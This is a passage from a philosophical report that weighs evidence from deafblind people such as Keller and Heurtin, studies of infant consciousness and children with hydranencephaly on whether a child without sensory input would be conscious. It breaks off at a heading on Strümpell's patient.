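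In 1837 Samuel Gridley Howe, the director of a school for the blind in Boston, took Laura Bridgman as a pupil. He stuck labels with raised letters on objects such as a key and a spoon, and she learned to match loose labels to the objects. Then he cut the labels into single letters, which she learned to put in order. Howe thought that she had only been imitating him until then, and that she suddenly understood she could use the letters to tell others what was in her mind. She later learned fingerspelling, in which each letter is a position of the fingers that the other person feels. Howe reported that she spelled on her fingers in her sleep.

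Heurtin is the more important case for the thought experiment. The subtitle of Louis Arnould's biography, *Une Âme en Prison* (second edition, 1903), describes her as blind, deaf and mute from birth. Her family history makes this plausible. Derenne's *Dossier pédagogique*, a school guide to a film about Heurtin, reproduces a 1955 account by her younger sister Marthe, who was also deafblind. Their parents were first cousins, and several of the nine children had poor sight, poor hearing or both, which suggests an inherited condition. But nobody could measure a baby's hearing when Heurtin was born in 1885, and some inherited conditions remove a sense gradually. One of the sisters could hear, and a deaf brother had a little sight for most of his life. Heurtin may therefore have had some sight or hearing in infancy that nobody noticed.

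Her father brought her to the convent of Larnay, near Poitiers, in 1895. When she realised that he and her great-aunt had left, she flew into a rage that hardly eased for two months. She rolled on the ground, beat it with her fists and howled. The nuns sometimes had to carry her home from walks by the shoulders and legs, and labourers who saw this seemed to think the nuns were trying to kill her.

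The anthropologist Marcel Jousse quoted this description in a 1933 lecture, reprinted in Association Marcel Jousse's *Marie et Marthe Heurtin sur la bouche de Marcel Jousse* (2013). He claimed that Heurtin had only physiological reflexes at this stage and compared her to Condillac's statue. The description doesn't support his claim, because a reflex is a fixed response to a present stimulus, but her rage began because two particular people were absent.

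Heurtin's teacher, Sister Sainte-Marguerite, noticed that she was very attached to a small pocket knife. The nun took the knife away, moved one of the girl's hands across the other as if cutting, and gave the knife back. After several repetitions, Heurtin made the sign herself to ask for the knife. The nun next worked on a sign for egg, a food Heurtin loved. On the first day Heurtin didn't make the sign, so she had to eat meat instead and growled over it. The next day she made the sign. Eventually the nuns stopped laying her place at table because she could ask for whatever she needed.

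According to Jousse, the nuns had also tried to go straight from objects to spelled words, but this was too big a step. Fingerspelling worked once she had learned signs that resembled what they stood for. Derenne writes that she mastered it, along with Braille, in a little over a year. To teach her adjectives, Sister Sainte-Marguerite had her feel a tall resident and then a short one. To teach her poverty and wealth, the nun had her feel a man in rags and somebody with jewellery and coins in their pockets.

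Derenne also reproduces a short note that Heurtin later wrote about her childhood. When she was seven, her parents tried to leave her at another institution. She remembered being afraid of the train and clinging to her uncle's neck. After her parents left, she screamed with anger, thought about them continually and wanted to run away and find them. She wrote that she had loved them as animals do, without knowing why. The institution sent her home because the staff thought she was mad or an imbecile. She also recalled that everything she touched used to make her angry because she understood none of it.

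This note is the closest thing we have to a report from the child in Case A. Heurtin wrote it years later, at the request of a man preparing an article, and her comparison with animals may come from the nuns. But her fear of the train and longing for her parents fit what other people saw her do, and nothing in the note suggests that she lacked feelings before she learned to sign.

### What Keller did before she had words

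Keller had begun to speak before her illness, and for years afterwards she kept part of one word, saying "wah-wah" for water. In *The Story of My Life* (1903), she describes the signs she invented at home. To ask for ice cream, she mimed turning the freezer handle and shivered. When she wanted her companion Martha Washington, the cook's daughter, to hunt for eggs with her, she put her doubled-up hands on the ground to mean something round in the grass.

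Much of what she describes took planning or some grasp of other people. She locked her mother in the pantry for three hours and laughed when she felt the pounding on the door. She later locked up her new teacher, Anne Sullivan, and hid the key. When she found her baby sister asleep in her doll's cradle, she tipped the baby out. She noticed that other people talked with their mouths, so she touched their lips and moved her own. When this had no result, she kicked and screamed until she was exhausted.

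Sullivan arrived in March 1887, and her letters from those weeks describe Keller before she understood any spelled words. In one letter, Keller searched Sullivan's bag, apparently for sweets. Sullivan pointed to herself and to a trunk in the hall, then made Keller's own sign for eating. Keller ran downstairs and told her mother by signs that there were sweets in the trunk. She had not touched the sweets and they were not in front of her, so she had some means of reporting absent things before she had language.

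Sullivan began spelling words into Keller's hand on her first full day, starting with "doll". Keller copied the movements for several weeks without knowing they were words, and she kept confusing "mug" and "water". Then Sullivan held one of the girl's hands under a pump and spelled "water" into the other. Keller suddenly understood, and she spent the rest of the day learning names for things. She described feeling something forgotten come back. She may have been remembering the word she had learned as a baby, in which case her early hearing contributed to this breakthrough.

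### Did Keller deny that she had been conscious?

In *The World I Live In* (1908), Keller describes the same years differently. Before her teacher came, she writes, "I did not know that I am." She calls this period an "unconscious, yet conscious time of nothingness" in which she had no will, intellect, hope, joy or love. This changed when she learned the words "I" and "me": "Then consciousness first existed for me."

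People who believe that consciousness requires language can take these sentences literally, and so can people who hold a higher-order theory, which ties consciousness to representing one's own mental states. Keller writes that she never compared one mental state with another, so she didn't notice any change in her mind when her lessons began. On this interpretation, anger and hunger drove her behaviour before the lessons, but there was nothing it was like to be her.

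But on the same pages she also says that she felt anger, satisfaction and desire. She felt the jar of a slamming door and the discomfort of being wet. When she wanted ice cream, she tasted it on her tongue and felt the freezer turning in her hand, although neither was there. This is experience in the sense the thought experiment needs, and it is fairly rich, since it includes an imagined taste and movement. Her denials are mostly about thinking and knowing that she existed, so a better interpretation is that she had experiences but lacked words and a concept of herself.

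In ordinary speech, "conscious" often means thoughtful or self-aware, and Keller seems to use it this way. In her autobiography she says that her illness plunged her into "the unconsciousness of a new-born baby". She presumably didn't mean that babies feel nothing, since she then describes the pain of the illness and her mother's attempts to soothe her.

Even the claim that she lacked a self may be too strong. She resented her sister for taking her place in her mother's lap, so she was keeping track of her own position in the family. She knew she was different from other people before Sullivan came, and after kicking her nurse she felt something "akin to regret". She may have lacked the thought "I exist" and still distinguished herself from others in practice, as many animals seem to.

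There is one argument for the literal interpretation. Even if Keller's desires had been entirely unconscious, as an adult with language she might still have looked back on her behaviour and described it as feeling, because people do supply motives for things they did without thinking. But this would make her testimony useless, so anyone who uses the argument can't also rely on her statement that consciousness began with the word "I".

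### How far to trust her memory

Keller was six when Sullivan arrived and 27 or 28 when she published *The World I Live In*. Most adults remember very little from their first few years, and events are harder to recall in words if they happened before a person learned those words. Keller opens her autobiography by warning that "fact and fancy look alike" when she tries to sort her earliest impressions, and she says she was told some of the stories from her infancy.

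Keller's way of writing gave other people further chances to shape the account. The story first appeared in a magazine in 1902. She wrote it in Braille and on a typewriter, then corrected the text as her teacher, Sullivan, read it back to her. Sullivan was therefore involved in both the events and the written record.

At eleven, Keller wrote a story, "The Frost King", that closely followed a published story by Margaret Canby. Somebody had apparently spelled Canby's story into her hand about three years earlier, but Keller didn't remember it. She later admitted that she couldn't always tell her own thoughts from what she had read.

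Keller was a follower of the eighteenth-century mystic Emanuel Swedenborg, and his ideas may have influenced her chapter about the time before her soul awoke. He taught that freedom and rationality are the two faculties that make someone human. Keller concludes from her memories that a person comes into being when two faculties open, which she names as freedom of will and rationality. She may have found Swedenborg's ideas true to her experience, but she may also have interpreted her memories to fit them.

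Her evidence for having had no thoughts is also odd. She says she remembers, through touch, that she never wrinkled her forehead in the act of thinking. But people often think without frowning, and a child who hides a key after locking a door has presumably thought about what will happen next.

The two books also disagree. In the later one, Keller says that before her education she had no joy or anticipation and never felt that she loved anything. In the earlier one, she says that the thought of going out into the sunshine made her hop and skip, that she loved the inventor Alexander Graham Bell as soon as he understood her signs, and that she waited on the porch because she guessed something unusual was about to happen. The earlier book is not neutral either, and contains plenty of romantic decoration. But other people saw the pranks, signs and rages, and Sullivan's letters confirm behaviour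 of this kind, so they deserve more weight than Keller's general statements about the nature of her mind.

### The Zagorsk school

Keller's later account resembles one in Soviet philosophy. Ivan Sokolyansky, a teacher in Kharkiv, began working with deafblind children in the 1920s. His student Alexander Meshcheryakov continued the work and helped found a home for deafblind children in Zagorsk, near Moscow, in 1963.

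Meshcheryakov reported that some children arrived almost inert. They sat where someone had put them and did not explore or look for nearby food. He held that even the urge to explore has to develop through what he called shared activity. To teach a child to eat with a spoon, an adult put the spoon in the child's hand and guided it through the whole movement. As the child took over part of the movement, the adult reduced the help by the same amount. The child became passive if the adult did too much and gave up if the adult let go too early. Children then learned to dress and wash in the same way. Signs grew out of these routines, since the beginning of a familiar movement could stand for the whole, and words came after signs.

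The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov argued that a deafblind child whom nobody has taught has a living brain but no mind, not even a primitive one. He thought a mind forms when a child learns to use objects that people have made, such as spoons and cups, the way other people use them, and not simply as the brain matures. Sighted children learn this so easily that nobody notices it happening. Ilyenkov thought that teaching deafblind children revealed the process because it happened more slowly.

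If he was right, the untaught child in Case A would be a serious problem for the complexity view. The child would have a human brain, with all its billions of neurons, but no mental life, so a defender of premise 1 would have to argue that the brain had not developed enough complexity.

Ilyenkov's main evidence was four former pupils who entered the psychology faculty of Moscow State University in 1971 and graduated in 1977: Sergei Sirotkin, Alexander Suvorov, Natalia Korneeva and Yuri Lerner. But critics pointed out that all four had had some sight or hearing when they were young. Suvorov, for example, lost his sight at about three and his hearing at about nine, so he had years of spoken language before he became deafblind. The pupils' success therefore can't show that shared activity builds a mind from nothing.

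Some of the critics were deafblind themselves. Sirotkin, one of the four, became a leading opponent of the official story and objected to the myths about his own education. Suvorov admired Ilyenkov and defended much of his philosophy, but he too accepted that Ilyenkov had exaggerated. David Bakhurst and Carol Padden described the work and the dispute for English-speaking readers in 1991.

The inert children are better evidence for Ilyenkov's view than the four students, because nobody doubts that some of them had very little early sight or hearing. But they may have been inactive for other reasons. The infections that cause deafblindness can also damage the brain. Some families and institutions had also left these children in bed for years or done everything for them, which may make a sighted child passive too.

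Heurtin and Keller show that a deafblind child can want things, miss people and plan without being taught by a special method. This doesn't completely refute Ilyenkov, because both grew up in families, where they ate, dressed and played with other people, and he could count this as shared activity.

His claim also concerns more than experience, because by a mind he meant the ability to act on images of things and find one's way among them. A child might lack that ability and still feel hungry. Meshcheryakov's method relied on needs like hunger, which gave the child a reason to accept the spoon. Neither man showed that the hunger was unfelt, and a child who can't look for food can still be in pain.

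### Children born deafblind today

Studies of living children avoid the problem of memory, but they use "born deafblind" more broadly than this report does. The French institute INSEI, which trains teachers for inclusive education, counts deafblindness as congenital if it is present at birth or appears before the child acquires language, because children need good sight or hearing to pick up a language naturally from the people around them. This definition is sensible for teachers, but it can group Bridgman, and arguably Keller, with children who never saw or heard anything.

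Even with the wider definition, the condition is rare. Jesper Dammeyer, a Danish psychologist, estimated in 2010 that about one person in 29,000 in Denmark was congenitally deafblind. The World Federation of the Deafblind estimated in 2018 that 0.2% of the world's population has severe deafblindness of any kind, but most of these people are older and lost their senses late. In the United States, a national register lists about 10,000 deafblind people aged 21 or younger.

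Congenital rubella was once the leading cause of deafblindness in children. If a woman catches rubella early in pregnancy, the virus can damage the eyes, ears, heart and brain of the fetus. An epidemic in the 1960s left about 20,000 American babies with the syndrome. Vaccination has nearly eliminated it in many countries. Extreme prematurity is another cause, because it can damage the retina, hearing and the brain.

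CHARGE syndrome is now the most common known genetic cause of deafblindness in countries with good vaccination. It affects roughly one newborn in 10,000 and usually results from a change in a gene called CHD7. Children with CHARGE can have gaps in the tissues of the eye, malformed ears, heart defects and blocked nasal passages. Many also lack the semicircular canals, the parts of the inner ear that sense head rotation, and have little or no sense of smell. Some respond less than usual to pain. A child with severe CHARGE may therefore lack more senses than the child in Case A and be partway to Case B, though touch and bodily feeling remain.

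In another respect, most of these children have lost less than the imagined child. Few are both totally blind and profoundly deaf. Many can detect light, movement or large shapes, or hear some sounds with a hearing aid or a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the hearing nerve directly. Nearly nine in ten children on the American register have another disability, so when one of them doesn't learn to communicate, it is often impossible to tell whether the missing senses or a brain injury is responsible.

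### Emotion, attention and communication

Researchers have studied emotion in such children for almost a century. In 1932 the psychologist Florence Goodenough described a ten-year-old girl, reportedly deafblind from birth, who had learned no language. Goodenough dropped a small doll down the neck of the girl's dress. The girl seemed startled, searched for the doll, became annoyed when she couldn't reach it, and laughed when she pulled it out.

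The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt later filmed children born deafblind to find out whether people have to learn facial expressions by watching others. The children smiled during play, laughed, cried, frowned, and stamped their feet when angry. Some recognised strangers by smell and pushed them away. He concluded that the main facial expressions are largely innate.

An innate expression might appear without any feeling behind it, so a smile alone is weak evidence of experience. Goodenough's observations are stronger evidence because the girl's expressions matched the situation as it changed, and she searched with her hands until she had what she wanted. We would take the same behaviour in a sighted ten-year-old as clear evidence of frustration and pleasure, and there is no obvious reason to use a different standard for her.

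More recent studies concentrate on interaction between a child and an adult. In 2009 Dammeyer followed five congenitally deafblind children who had received cochlear implants between the ages of two and four. Their attention and emotional responses improved, and they used objects more when interacting with adults, although spoken language was not the main benefit. In the Netherlands, Marga Martens and colleagues (2017) trained the caregivers of four people with congenital deafblindness and intellectual disabilities to notice and share their emotions. Afterwards the four showed more positive and less negative emotion. These studies are small, and observers had to judge the emotions from video, which is hard when somebody's movements are unusual.

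A Norwegian teacher, Gunnar Vege, filmed an example that comes closer to a report. He and Ingerid, a congenitally deafblind young woman, were handling crabs, and she felt one on her arm. Later she touched the same place on her arm to bring up the episode, and he answered by touching it too. Teachers of deafblind people now look for such gestures because a caregiver who expects only words or standard signs can easily miss them.

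She made the gesture in conversation with the person who had been there and continued when he replied. This suggests that she remembered the crab and wanted to share the memory, rather than that she was only rubbing an arm that had become sensitive. Still, the gesture has no grammar, and an observer could read too much into it.

### Why touch limits the evidence

These lives make it very hard to believe that the child in Case A would be unconscious. Before they were educated, Bridgman, Keller and Heurtin behaved in ways that we take to show feeling in any other child. Once they had language, Keller and Heurtin remembered wants, fears and anger from before then. Keller could see and hear early in life, so her case is weaker evidence about a child who never could, but Heurtin's case, Goodenough's observations and the later studies support the same conclusion. These cases also give us good reason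 to think that language is not necessary for experience, although most of these children had some signs of their own for communicating.

These cases provide only limited evidence about Case B, because all these people could feel objects, faces and other people's hands, and every method of teaching them used touch. Bridgman had almost no sense of smell and little taste, so perhaps neither is necessary, but she could still feel with all of her skin. The fact that people remain conscious without sight, hearing or smell does not show that they would remain conscious without any outward sense at all. Touch may have done what another sense would have done if touch had been missing, just as a person can live without either kidney but not without both.

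Case B also removes most of the evidence we relied on. The child could still be hungry or in pain, and might cry, but it could not search for a doll or miss a particular person it had never felt. Sister Sainte-Marguerite's method would fail at the first step because the child could not feel the knife or her hands. Observers would have to rely on the kind of evidence they use for newborns, such as responses to pain.

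Nobody in this literature has been in Case C, where even hunger and pain are missing. The nearest medical cases are people like a nineteenth-century patient of the physician Adolf Strümpell. The patient had lost most of his sensation, and nearly all the rest could be blocked, but he had grown up with working senses.

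## Is a newborn conscious before it has language?

Keller and Heurtin described their early lives years afterwards, so we depend on their memories. Researchers can record brain activity in babies who have not yet learned a language. But babies cannot confirm what a recording means, so researchers have to rely on signs of consciousness that they have checked in adults.

### Surgery without anaesthesia

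Doctors once doubted that babies feel pain. Scientific American's *When does consciousness emerge in babies?* describes the case of Jeffrey Lawson, who was born prematurely in February 1985 and soon needed heart surgery. The doctors gave him only Pavulon, a muscle relaxant that prevents movement, so he was awake throughout the operation but couldn't make the movements that might have shown pain. He died five weeks later. The anaesthesiologist told his mother that there was no evidence that premature babies felt pain.

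Until the 1980s, surgeons routinely operated on babies with little or no anaesthesia. Doctors had a medical reason for caution, since general anaesthesia can cause breathing problems in infants, as Psyche notes. But many also believed that a baby's efforts to escape a painful stimulus were only reflexes.

In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues published a small randomised trial with premature babies who needed an operation on a blood vessel near the heart. The babies who received fentanyl, a strong painkiller, had weaker hormonal stress responses than the others and seemed to recover better. Surgeons now use anaesthesia as standard, but practice in smaller procedures took longer to change. *Markers of consciousness in infants* (Frohlich and Bayne, 2024) notes that around 2000, intensive care staff still routinely put breathing tubes into newborns without pain relief.

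The trial did not prove that babies consciously feel pain, because stress hormones can rise in an unconscious patient. Researchers later found that painful stimuli increase the oxygen supply to parts of a premature baby's cortex that they associate with conscious experience, and Scientific American concludes from this that such babies do feel pain. Frohlich and Bayne are more cautious, because they know of no well-confirmed way to distinguish pain in a young baby from nociception, the nervous system's processing of harmful stimuli, which can occur without any feeling. Doctors did not need to settle this before changing their practice, because a serious chance that babies suffer, together with evidence that the stress harms them, is reason enough to relieve pain whenever it is safe.

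### Early and late onset

Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in the cradle*, distinguish two kinds of views about when consciousness begins. On late-onset views, consciousness requires mental abilities that babies are unlikely to have before their first birthday. On early-onset views, it is probably present at birth or soon after, and may begin in the last three months of pregnancy.

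Late-onset views often rely on higher-order theories, because young babies may be unable to represent their own mental states. In 2003 the psychologists Josef Perner and Zoltan Dienes tentatively put the beginning of consciousness between 12 and 15 months, give or take three months. In the 1990s the philosopher Peter Carruthers defended a version that requires some grasp of the difference between how things are and how they seem, which children may not have until they are three or four. Such views imply that a ten-month-old who screams after burning a hand probably feels nothing. The theory behind them therefore needs very strong support, though this implication does not refute them.

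Supporters of theories that locate consciousness in the sensory parts of the cortex, such as recurrent processing theory, have tended to accept that newborns are conscious, because these areas mature early. The philosopher Claudia Passos-Ferreira writes in *Can We Detect Consciousness in Newborn Infants?* that supporters of more cognitive theories, including global workspace theory, tended to deny it. Some of them now agree there is evidence for newborn consciousness, because the cognitive processes they consider important seem to work earlier than they had thought. The paediatrician Hugo Lagercrantz doubts that a fetus is conscious, but thinks a newborn's imitation of its parents and strong reaction to human voices may be signs of minimal consciousness.

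The late-onset view has few supporters today. *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) reports the answers of 247 people who attended two conferences in 2025. Of these, 75% said newborns are typically conscious, 9% said they are not, and 16% were undecided. The largest group, 44%, thought consciousness begins before birth but not before 24 weeks of pregnancy. Only 6% put it at six months or later, although 49% put *self*-consciousness that late. The respondents were self-selected and most attendees did not respond, so the figures are a rough guide to expert opinion.

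### Networks, attention and combining the senses

Bayne and colleagues base their case for early consciousness on four kinds of evidence: brain networks, attention, how babies combine their senses, and how they respond to surprise.

The default mode network is a group of brain areas that is most active when a person rests or daydreams. Other networks, in the frontal and parietal cortex, become active during demanding tasks. In conscious adults, one tends to quieten as the other becomes active, and anaesthesia disrupts this pattern. Hu, Cusack and Naci (2022), in *Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness*, found these networks and a weaker form of the alternation in nearly 300 full-term newborns and in 73 premature babies who had reached full-term age. In 2025 Naci and colleagues reported that newborns have "small-world" connectivity, an arrangement that lets information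 travel efficiently across the brain. Most of the premature babies in that study, born at 32 to 35 weeks, had it too, in a less developed form.

Researchers usually scan newborns while they sleep, so these results concern what the brain is equipped to do rather than what the baby is experiencing. They are also only indirect evidence of consciousness. Passos-Ferreira points out that connections within the default mode network sometimes persist in unconscious people, and nobody has shown that these networks are necessary or sufficient for consciousness.

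Some kinds of attention are better evidence of consciousness. When adults attend to one image, they often miss a second that follows very quickly, an effect called the attentional blink. In adults, it occurs only if they consciously saw the first image. Five-month-olds show a similar effect with faces, though in the same test it lasts about 1,200 milliseconds for them and 200 for adults. By four months, babies can also resist looking at a flash if they have learned that something more attractive will soon appear elsewhere. Newborns turn towards a sudden flash, but this is weaker evidence because people can respond to such stimuli without being aware of them. For example, people with blindsight, who report seeing nothing in part of their visual field after brain damage, can often point to an object there.

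If the long blink reflects conscious perception, babies take in the world much more slowly than adults. According to Trinity College Dublin's *New research sheds fresh light on mystery of infant consciousness*, they are also probably aware of fewer things at once, but can more easily process some unfamiliar information, such as the sounds of foreign languages.

The evidence about combining the senses comes mainly from the McGurk effect. When adults hear the syllable "ba" while watching lips form "ga", they usually hear "da". The effect disappears if a visual trick keeps them from consciously seeing the lips, so it seems to require conscious sight. Babies show the effect reliably from five months and less reliably from four. Simpler combinations of the senses can occur unconsciously, so the argument assumes that if the McGurk effect requires consciousness in adults, it also does in babies.

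### The tone experiment

The fourth kind of evidence comes from what researchers call the local–global test, in which babies listen to short series of sounds. Moser, Schleger and colleagues (2020), in *Magnetoencephalographic signatures of hierarchical rule learning in newborns*, used the following version:

1. Play four tones in a row, with the last one different from the others: low, low, low, high.
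2. Repeat this series 30 times, so that a high tone at the end becomes normal.
3. Play another 180 series. Three quarters of them follow the same pattern, but in the rest, at irregular intervals, all four tones are low.
4. In a separate session, make four low tones the normal pattern and the high ending the rare one.
5. Compare the brain's responses to the last tone in the normal and the rare series.

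A high tone after three low ones breaks a local pattern because it differs from the tones just before it. A rare series breaks a global pattern because it differs from most of the earlier series. The most informative case is four low tones in a session where the last tone is normally high. A brain that only compared each tone with the one before would detect no change in this series. To respond to the unexpected repetition, the brain has to keep some record of the earlier series over several seconds.

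Adults show two main responses to such sounds. The early one, about 100 milliseconds after a changed tone, also occurs during sleep and in coma. The later one, the P300, is an electrical wave that scalp electrodes detect roughly 300 milliseconds after a surprising event. Because a P300 to a local change can occur without consciousness, researchers look for a P300 to the global change, which they have found mostly in people who are awake and paying attention. This marker is imperfect. Athina Tzovara and colleagues reported in 2015 that the brains of some comatose patients responded to rare series, although other researchers disputed their interpretation.

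Basirat, Dehaene and Dehaene-Lambertz (2014), in *A hierarchy of cortical responses to sequence violations in three-month-old infants*, tested 29 babies between 11 and 15 weeks old. The babies heard series of the vowels "a" and "i" instead of tones, and saw pictures of speaking faces that kept them awake and interested. Rare series produced a slow wave over the front of the head about 900 to 1,200 milliseconds after the last vowel, even when the rare series was one vowel repeated four times.

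The babies' wave was negative and frontal, whereas the adult P300 is positive and strongest over the centre of the head, so the babies' wave is not simply a late P300. Basirat and colleagues compare the two because both follow global surprises, and they attribute the differences to the baby's immature brain. That is plausible, but it means researchers cannot simply look for the adult signal in a baby and infer consciousness from it.

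The newborn results are weaker than many summaries suggest. Moser's team recruited 33 babies and got usable recordings from 20, aged 13 to 59 days. The babies clearly responded to local changes, but the team found no response to global changes in the period it had chosen beforehand, 800 to 1,000 milliseconds after the last tone. The team then searched the whole period after the last tone in the 15 babies with complete data and found a difference in the window from 720 to 745 milliseconds. This difference was clear in the five babies with the most variable heart rates and absent in the five with the least variable.

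Moser and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory and say it needs confirmation. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, which raises the risk of a false positive. A variable heart rate suggests that a baby is awake or in active sleep, the newborn equivalent of the stage in which adults have most of their vivid dreams. Passos-Ferreira describes these babies as awake and in their first week, but all were older and some may have been asleep. Adults do not show the global response in the equivalent stage of sleep. If the babies were asleep, newborn sleep may be different, or the response may not be a sign of consciousness in babies.

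Moser, Schleger and colleagues (2021), in *Magnetoencephalographic signatures of conscious processing before birth*, tried a similar test on 56 fetuses, using sensors on the mother's abdomen. From 35 weeks, the fetuses responded to global changes but not to local ones. Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz, who worked on both infant studies, has objected that a fetus may hear the whole series as a single sound. A rare series would then be one changed sound among many, and responding to it would not require consciousness. Moser stresses that the results do not show that a fetus is conscious.

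### How many signs are enough?

No single result settles the question, so Frohlich and Bayne argue that if many signs of consciousness that researchers have checked in adults first appear at about the same age, we can reasonably infer that consciousness is present by then. This "cluster" method does not depend on one theory or on any one sign being reliable. The signs should rarely occur without consciousness. A missing sign counts against consciousness only if conscious beings usually have it, so babies' inability to report anything does not count against their being conscious.

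Frohlich and Bayne conclude that babies are probably conscious by five months, if not earlier. They also think evidence from brain networks makes it plausible that babies have at least brief periods of consciousness from birth or soon after, but they add that nobody has yet observed in newborns the behavioural signs in their cluster.

Another study supports the five-month estimate. A French team that included Dehaene and Dehaene-Lambertz showed 80 babies aged 5, 12 or 15 months faces hard to detect among other patterns. The older babies had a slow brain wave similar to the P300, and the five-month-olds had a weaker, later one.

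Taylor and Bremner (2024), in *Cluster Kinds and the Developmental Origins of Consciousness*, welcome the method but argue that Bayne and colleagues chose signs that appear early, while others appear late. The method's answer therefore depends on which signs one includes. Frohlich and Bayne admit that nobody knows how much weight each sign should have. A second problem is that many abilities improve together as a baby's brain matures, so several signs could appear at five months even if consciousness had begun long before or had not yet begun.

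A result from visual masking seems to favour late onset. When an object appears briefly and is followed by four dots around its location, adults often fail to see it. Yusuke Nakashima and colleagues found that the dots do not have this effect on babies under seven months. They suggested that the dots work by disrupting the feedback that recurrent processing theory requires for visual experience, and that young babies lack this feedback.

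Passos-Ferreira considers three interpretations. Young babies may lack visual experience, the theory may be wrong, or babies may have an early form of feedback that is enough for seeing but that the dots do not disrupt. She finds the last the most attractive for supporters of the theory, though she calls it speculative. It would be strange to treat babies' responses to objects that adults miss as evidence that babies see nothing. Even if babies lack visual experience, they could still feel touch or hunger.

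Passos-Ferreira concludes that the question is still open but that the case for newborn consciousness is strong. That seems right for babies of five months and perhaps of three. For the first days of life, the tone experiment provides only weak evidence, so the case depends more on brain networks and newborns' behavior.

### The connections that form before birth

The connections that carry sensory signals from the thalamus to the cortex form at about 24 to 26 weeks of pregnancy. Most researchers think consciousness needs a working thalamocortical system, so they treat this as the earliest it could begin. It could begin much later, because the connections alone may not be enough. Chemicals in the womb also keep the fetus sedated, and Lagercrantz notes that it sleeps most of the time.

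When spinal anaesthesia blocks the signals that travel up a young infant's spinal cord, the infant's brain activity resembles that of sleep, including slow waves. This suggests that incoming signals may matter more to a young brain than to an adult one. Frohlich and Bayne infer that the developing brain depends on these signals to stay conscious. This isn't proven, since a baby may simply fall asleep when it no longer feels much of its body. But if Frohlich and Bayne are right, the child in Case C would be at a disadvantage from the start, while the child in Case A would still receive all the signals that travel up the spinal cord.

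If a fetus has any experience, the child in Case A would also have much of what an ordinary baby experiences before birth. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* points out that a fetus responds to touch, and that newborns explore through touch and movement before their vision has fully developed. It criticises research on consciousness for concentrating on adult vision.

The brain's spontaneous electrical activity generally becomes more complex around birth, and it is more complex in active sleep than in quiet sleep. We would expect this if consciousness emerged gradually with growing complexity. But the brain's response to sounds becomes less complex as pregnancy continues, especially in male fetuses. Frohlich and Bayne do not know why, and they want better recordings before they use complexity as a sign of consciousness in infants.

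### Children with almost no cortex

If consciousness depends on the complexity of the cortex, children who have hardly any cortex should not be conscious. Children with hydranencephaly lose most of their cerebral hemispheres before birth, often because of a loss of blood supply, and fluid fills the space. The brainstem usually survives, along with the cerebellum and some of the thalamus.

The neuroscientist Björn Merker described such children in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007). He had read thousands of messages in an internet group for their families, and spent a week with five of the families and their children, aged ten months to five years. He reported that the children were often awake and alert. They smiled and laughed when they were happy, fussed or arched their backs when they were not, and seemed to prefer certain people, toys and tunes. Some repeatedly kicked hanging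 objects to make them move. In 1999, Alan Shewmon and colleagues had reported that four similar children could tell familiar people from strangers.

Merker argued that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness. The upper brainstem receives information about the surroundings and the body's position and needs, and it has to combine these to select the next action. In his view, the cortex enriches this experience but does not create it.

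One objection is that these children usually keep small remnants of cortex, which might be responsible for what they do. Merker replied that the remnants don't match the children's behavior. Some of the visual cortex often survives and the auditory cortex usually doesn't, yet the children tend to respond better to sounds than to sights. A more difficult objection is that smiling and crying could come from brainstem circuits that produce no experience. Parents may also see more in a child's movements than a stranger would. The children's preferences for particular people are harder to dismiss, because they require learning. But learning can sometimes be unconscious too, so it remains unproven that these children are conscious.

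If Merker is right, consciousness does not require a complex cortex. This would remove the main reason for thinking that consciousness cannot begin before 24 weeks of pregnancy, and poor development of the cortex would not by itself make the imagined child unconscious. It would not refute premise 1, which is about what is sufficient for consciousness, and a defender of complexity could say that the brainstem is complex enough. In the survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, which allowed more than one answer, 28% of respondents chose systems below the cortex as a main basis of infant consciousness, and 42% chose the sensory cortex.

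### Which tests could the child take?

Most tests for babies rely on sounds or pictures, so the child in Case A would fail them even if it were fully conscious. Some of the tests would work with touch instead. The table shows what would be possible in principle, but most of the alternatives are untested.

| Sign | Usual test | Case A: no sight or hearing | Case B: bodily signals only |
|---|---|---|---|
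| Brain networks | A scan while the baby rests or sleeps | Works as it is | Works as it is |
| Attentional blink | Two pictures in quick succession | Two touches in quick succession | Perhaps two movements of the child's limbs |
| Combining the senses | A voice and moving lips | Touch combined with smell or movement | Perhaps two kinds of bodily signal |
| Response to a broken global pattern | Series of tones or vowels | Series of taps on the skin | Perhaps series of limb movements |
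| Change in sniffing | Pleasant and unpleasant smells | Works as it is | Impossible |

In Case C, only the scan would be possible. It would be hard to interpret, because researchers know these networks from babies whose brains have received sensory signals.

A touch version of the tone experiment seems feasible. In 2018 Guannan Shen and colleagues found an early response to unexpected touches in babies of six and seven months, but this kind of response can occur without consciousness. Researchers would still have to show that the brain also detects a rare series of touches, and that in adults it does so only when they are conscious. *Validating electrical stimulation through the somatosensory system* discusses the local–global design in connection with the somatosensory system, which carries touch and other bodily sensations.

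The sniff test was developed for adults with disorders of consciousness, in whom changes in sniffing in response to different smells can indicate consciousness. Frohlich and Bayne suggest adapting it for babies, since newborns prefer the smell of their mother's breast. The test would suit Case A well if the child can smell, but many children with CHARGE syndrome cannot.

A simpler experiment needs only touch and bodily feeling. In 1997 Philippe Rochat and Susan Hespos touched the cheeks of newborns and watched for rooting, in which a baby turns its head and opens its mouth to feed. The babies rooted much more often when an experimenter's finger touched their cheek than when their own hand did. A baby that touches its own cheek feels the touch in both the hand and the cheek, as Condillac imagined for his statue. *Self-Unity as Ground Zero of Learning and Development* argues from such research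 that newborns have an implicit awareness of their own bodies long before they have a concept of themselves. The rooting experiment shows that a newborn's nervous system distinguishes its own body from other things without sight, hearing or language, and the child in Case A could do the same. The experiment alone does not show that this awareness is conscious, because a reflex could distinguish one touch from two.

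## What happens to consciousness when a brain has no input?

Newborns and deafblind people still receive input through touch, so the nearest evidence on Cases B and C comes from people and animals that grew up with working senses and later lost most or all of their input to illness, drugs, surgery or experiments.

*Mechanisms Underlying Disorders of Consciousness* distinguishes consciousness from connectedness to the environment and from responsiveness. A patient awake under a muscle relaxant, as Jeffrey Lawson was, cannot respond, and a dreamer is mostly disconnected, but both can be conscious. For Case C, we need to know whether consciousness can continue when disconnection is complete.

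### Strümpell's patient

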